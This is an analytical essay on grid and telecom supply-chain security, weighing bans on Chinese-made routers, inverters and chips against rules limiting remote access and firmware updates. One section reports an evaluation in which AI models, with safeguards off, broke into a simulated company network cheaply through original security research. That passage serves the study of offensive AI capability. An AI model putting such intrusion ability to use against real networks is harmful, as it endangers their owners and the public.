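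Cisco similarly concluded that the hackers had probably used a flaw from 2018 and genuine login details, according to *Cisco Publishes Known Exploitation Advisory* (2025), a notice from Western Australia's government security centre (WA SOC). A fix for the flaw already existed.

These advisories describe entry through flaws and stolen credentials, but none through a part planted by a Chinese manufacturer. The agencies don't claim to know every route, and the Salt Typhoon advisory calls initial access a "critical information gap". The advisory also links the campaign to three Chinese companies that sell cyber products and services to the army and the security ministry. None of the three is a well-known equipment exporter, but the link supports the view that Chinese companies work for the intelligence services.

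The March 2026 router listing nevertheless rests on a finding that foreign-produced routers "were directly implicated" in these attacks, according to the law firm Wiley's *FCC Adds Foreign Produced Consumer Grade Routers to Covered List*. That may be literally true, because American brands make most of their home routers abroad. Quartz reports that the ban covers these brands too, including Netgear and Cisco. But the routers that Volt Typhoon hijacked were easy targets because they were old, and making them in the United States would not have changed that.

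The intrusions don't prove that exclusion is useless. The largest American carriers had mostly avoided Huawei, so the hackers had to get into their networks another way. Chinese routers might have made the intrusions easier.

Excluding Chinese suppliers helps much more at sites that are already well defended against other attacks, such as those with patched firewalls. Suppose an attacker can get into a site through an ordinary flaw or a stolen password with probability *h*, and through a Chinese supplier with probability *s*. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − *h*)(1 − *s*), and excluding the supplier lowers it by *s*(1 − *h*). If *s* is 20%, a figure chosen only for illustration, exclusion lowers the total from 92% to 90% at a badly defended site where *h* is 90%, and from 28% to 10% at a well-defended site where *h* is 10%.

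The sum treats each site separately, which understates the danger from some suppliers. Hackers mostly have to break into utilities one at a time, while an inverter maker could send the same harmful file to every inverter it has online.

### Would a planted channel be saved for a conflict?

Supporters of exclusion reply that Beijing would save access through a supplier's equipment for a war over Taiwan, so nobody should expect to find it in use yet.

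Volt Typhoon's behavior supports part of this reply. The American agencies judge with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt equipment rather than collecting intelligence. It did little inside most networks except look around and renew its stolen passwords. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials, at a private meeting with American officials, had indirectly linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. China has publicly denied responsibility. If the Western account is right, Beijing prepares for sabotage in peacetime but holds back from carrying it out.

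But a state with dependable access through its equipment makers would have less need for the tedious work of renewing stolen passwords for five years. It might do so anyway, because military planners like to have more than one option and many of the networks the group entered contain little Chinese equipment. The intrusions are good evidence of what Beijing wants to be able to do, but only weak evidence about whether it could also do it through equipment makers.

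A government can still treat exclusion as insurance and weigh its price against the losses it might prevent. The International Energy Agency estimates that non-Chinese inverters cost $13 more per kilowatt for large solar farms. At that premium, buying other brands for all of Europe's 200 GW of Chinese-made inverters would have added about $2.6 billion. The real figure would be higher, because households pay a larger premium. Spain's main employers' federation estimated that the April 2025 blackout cost about €1.6 billion. On these rough numbers, exclusion from the start would have paid for itself if it prevented two such blackouts over the inverters' lives. Replacing inverters that already work would be much harder to justify.

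### Rules based on function

Governments could instead regulate what equipment can do, whoever made it. For an inverter or a chiller, a government could limit remote control by letting the maker receive readings but not send commands, except during a session that the owner opens. A one-way data link can enforce this in hardware. The government could also require the equipment to keep running on safe settings if its connection fails, and to accept commands only from an on-site controller.

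Firmware checks would work best if the device accepted only updates digitally signed by both the maker and an independent laboratory, so that the maker alone could not change the device. The owner would also keep the equipment on a separate network.

The two kinds of rule protect against different things:

| Danger | Ban on new Chinese equipment | Rules on function |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful update from a Chinese maker | Prevents it on new equipment only | Reduce it on old and new equipment |
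| Undocumented modem | Reduces it, if the ban also covers parts | Miss it unless someone inspects the device |
| Shutdown code present at delivery | Reduces it on new equipment | Limit the harm if the site can run without the device |
| Hacker with a stolen password | Little effect | Reduce it |
| Beijing withholds spare parts | Reduces the dependence slowly | No effect |

North America already has some rules of the second kind. NERC's supply chain standard requires utilities to assess the risks from their suppliers but bars no country's products, as Morgan Lewis points out. Texas's Lone Star Infrastructure Protection Act combines both kinds. It names countries, including China, but mainly governs who can connect to the equipment. Companies in the Texas power market must disclose equipment from those countries and certify that they don't give prohibited companies unauthorized access to critical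 systems, according to Advanced Power Alliance's *Smart Security for the Texas Grid* (2026). Lithuania's law on remote control is similar.

The Alliance, whose members have invested billions of dollars in Texas energy projects, argues that limiting remote access does far more for security than tracing parts further. Idaho National Laboratory's *Securing the Modern Grid* (2026) gives this some support. It lists persistent remote access and unencrypted communication among the weaknesses that could let someone change devices' settings or coordinate disruptions. Both weaknesses are common in equipment from every country.

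### The dispute over geography

In most of its complaints about the American grid order, the industry asks for rules based on technical risk instead of country of origin. Bonner (2026), in *Trump bulk power equipment ban sparks industry pushback*, found battery storage companies united on this. One person involved in the public comments said that companies were comfortable with the current standards and that many had asked the Energy Department to build on them. The companies in Trabish's article likewise wanted rules based on function and capability.

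*A Tailored Approach to Meet National Security Objectives* (2026), published by the Disruptive Competition Project of the technology trade group CCIA, accepts that the government should restrict products tied to foreign adversaries. It objects to treating a router from a trusted company in Japan or Mexico the same way. CCIA is therefore asking the government to narrow the geographic test that the storage companies want to drop.

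The storage companies have an interest in making this argument, because China makes most of the world's battery cells and sells them cheaply. One weakness in their argument is that applying a rule on function requires knowing what a device can do, and the maker supplies most of that information. British inspectors read Huawei's source code and still could not be sure what was running in the network, and the owner of a solar farm has far less information than they did. A rule on country of origin is easier to apply, because shipping documents are easy to check.

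Existing standards have not kept hackers out of every utility either. The security company Dragos reported in 2025 that Volt Typhoon had spent more than 300 days in the network of a small public utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. Small utilities often fall outside the strictest federal requirements, so the breach supports extending the rules as much as replacing them. The Advanced Power Alliance says more mid-sized plants have to comply from 2026.

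The Atlantic Council recommends that the Energy Department concentrate on battery management systems from adversarial countries, because these systems contain the smart components that someone could manipulate remotely. This test considers both origin and function, and it seems better than either a complete ban or a rule that ignores the maker. The August order would allow such a test because, according to Pillsbury, agencies may consider firmware, remote access and update mechanisms.

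### AI systems that find flaws cheaply

AI may change the balance between these approaches. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The network had no planted weaknesses, and both models did original security research to get in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The models had their safeguards switched off, faced no active defenders and began with some extra access because of a setup error, so a real network should be harder to break into.

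If a break-in costs a few hundred dollars, an attacker has less need of a manufacturer's help. Every maker's firmware contains flaws, and a criminal group could find them as easily as a state. Cheap attacks push *h* in the calculation above towards 90%, where excluding a supplier makes little difference. For the next few years, this strengthens the case for separated networks and manual controls, which help however the attacker gets in.

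The same models can also help defenders. An AI system could examine every update to an inverter before the owner installs it, which is more work than any laboratory could do by hand. That would weaken the argument that inspection can never keep up with updates. A maker might still disguise a shutdown function as an ordinary coding mistake, but a good model would probably report many such mistakes too.

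The maker usually has to fix the flaws that are found. Its nationality matters again here, because China's 48-hour reporting rule gives the Chinese government early notice of each flaw. If AI finds flaws by the thousand, that early notice becomes more valuable. If defenders eventually patch most flaws, *h* falls and a hostile maker's own access becomes one of the few ways left to get in. Easier flaw-finding therefore weakens the case for relying on exclusion now but could make the choice of supplier more important later.

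### From named companies to whole categories

The FCC began listing whole categories of foreign-made equipment, instead of naming companies, with drones on December 22, 2025, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). Holland & Knight (2026) expects more categories to follow.

A ban on a whole category of equipment is much harder to evade than a ban on listed companies. A listed company can sell its product under another brand, or sell the circuit board to a firm that is not listed. In July the FCC (2026) identified several such loopholes and proposed rules on relabelled products and on lists of the hardware and software inside each device.

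Excluding suppliers by country also catches companies that nobody suspects. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Foreign Inverter Ban*, the inverter finding was that foreign manufacturers, "particularly in China", may be able to cut off solar plants or push extra power into the grid. Yet the listing applies equally to Austrian and Chinese inverters. These categories can also start out very broad. The FCC has repeatedly amended the drone entry, and in July it had to exempt toy drones, Stoel Rives reports.

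Critics call the listings protectionist. For inverters, they are largely right, because the exemptions depend on American production rather than secure firmware. The government also has discretion over whether to grant a Conditional Approval, and can revoke it if the company knowingly breaks the terms. Troutman Pepper Locke adds that the listing works alongside new tariffs on polysilicon, the raw material of most solar panels.

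Protecting American factories can still serve security. A country with no inverter industry has no suppliers of its own if China stops selling, and a new factory may need protected customers to survive. But buying from existing factories in Germany or Japan would also reduce dependence on China. Excluding those factories from the American market leaves them with fewer sales over which to spread their costs when they compete with Chinese makers elsewhere. The grid order is better targeted in this respect, because its restrictions depend on a link to one of 24 embargoed countries or to an entity the Energy Department designates.

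*CCIA Submits FCC Comments on Expanded Supply Chain Risk List* (Jones 2026) estimates the cost of the FCC's 2026 listings at $5.3 billion over five years, rising to about $7.7 billion if the commission adopts its proposed rules. The Disruptive Competition Project attributes about $4.4 billion to restrictions based on where products are made. CCIA represents companies that would bear some of these costs, so its figures may be high. The $5.3 billion is about what the United States is paying to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment from its rural networks, but the listings don't remove any equipment already installed.

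### China's measures against American hardware

The Chinese government condemns this reasoning when Western governments apply it to Chinese companies, but has applied it to American ones. In March 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China opened a security review of Micron, the largest American maker of memory chips. In May it announced that Micron's products had "relatively serious" security problems, which it did not disclose, and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. A memory chip has no network connection of its own, so the public case was at least as weak as the American one against optical transceivers. The review began less than six months after the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and retaliation is a likely motive.

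China's restrictions hurt Micron anyway. In June 2023 the company said that about half its sales to customers headquartered in China were at risk, or a low double-digit percentage of its worldwide revenue. Reuters reported in October 2025 that Micron planned to stop supplying server chips to data centers in China because the business had never recovered.

The Chinese case against Nvidia's H20 rested on what was technically possible. Nvidia had designed this AI chip for sale in China under American export limits. On July 31, 2025, the Chinese regulator summoned the company to explain possible backdoors. It noted that American lawmakers wanted location tracking in advanced chips, and cited American experts who said the technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches. The regulator published no evidence that they did, but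 its worry was reasonable, because members of Congress had introduced a bill to require location checks and Nvidia, like Huawei, has to obey the laws of its home country.

In November 2025 Reuters reported that China had gone further, with guidance that new data centers receiving state money must use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, while officials would decide case by case on projects further along. China's motives were surely mixed, since the guidance also guarantees customers for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. It bars all foreign chips, including those from countries that have no dispute with China, just as the American inverter listing bars inverters from Austria.
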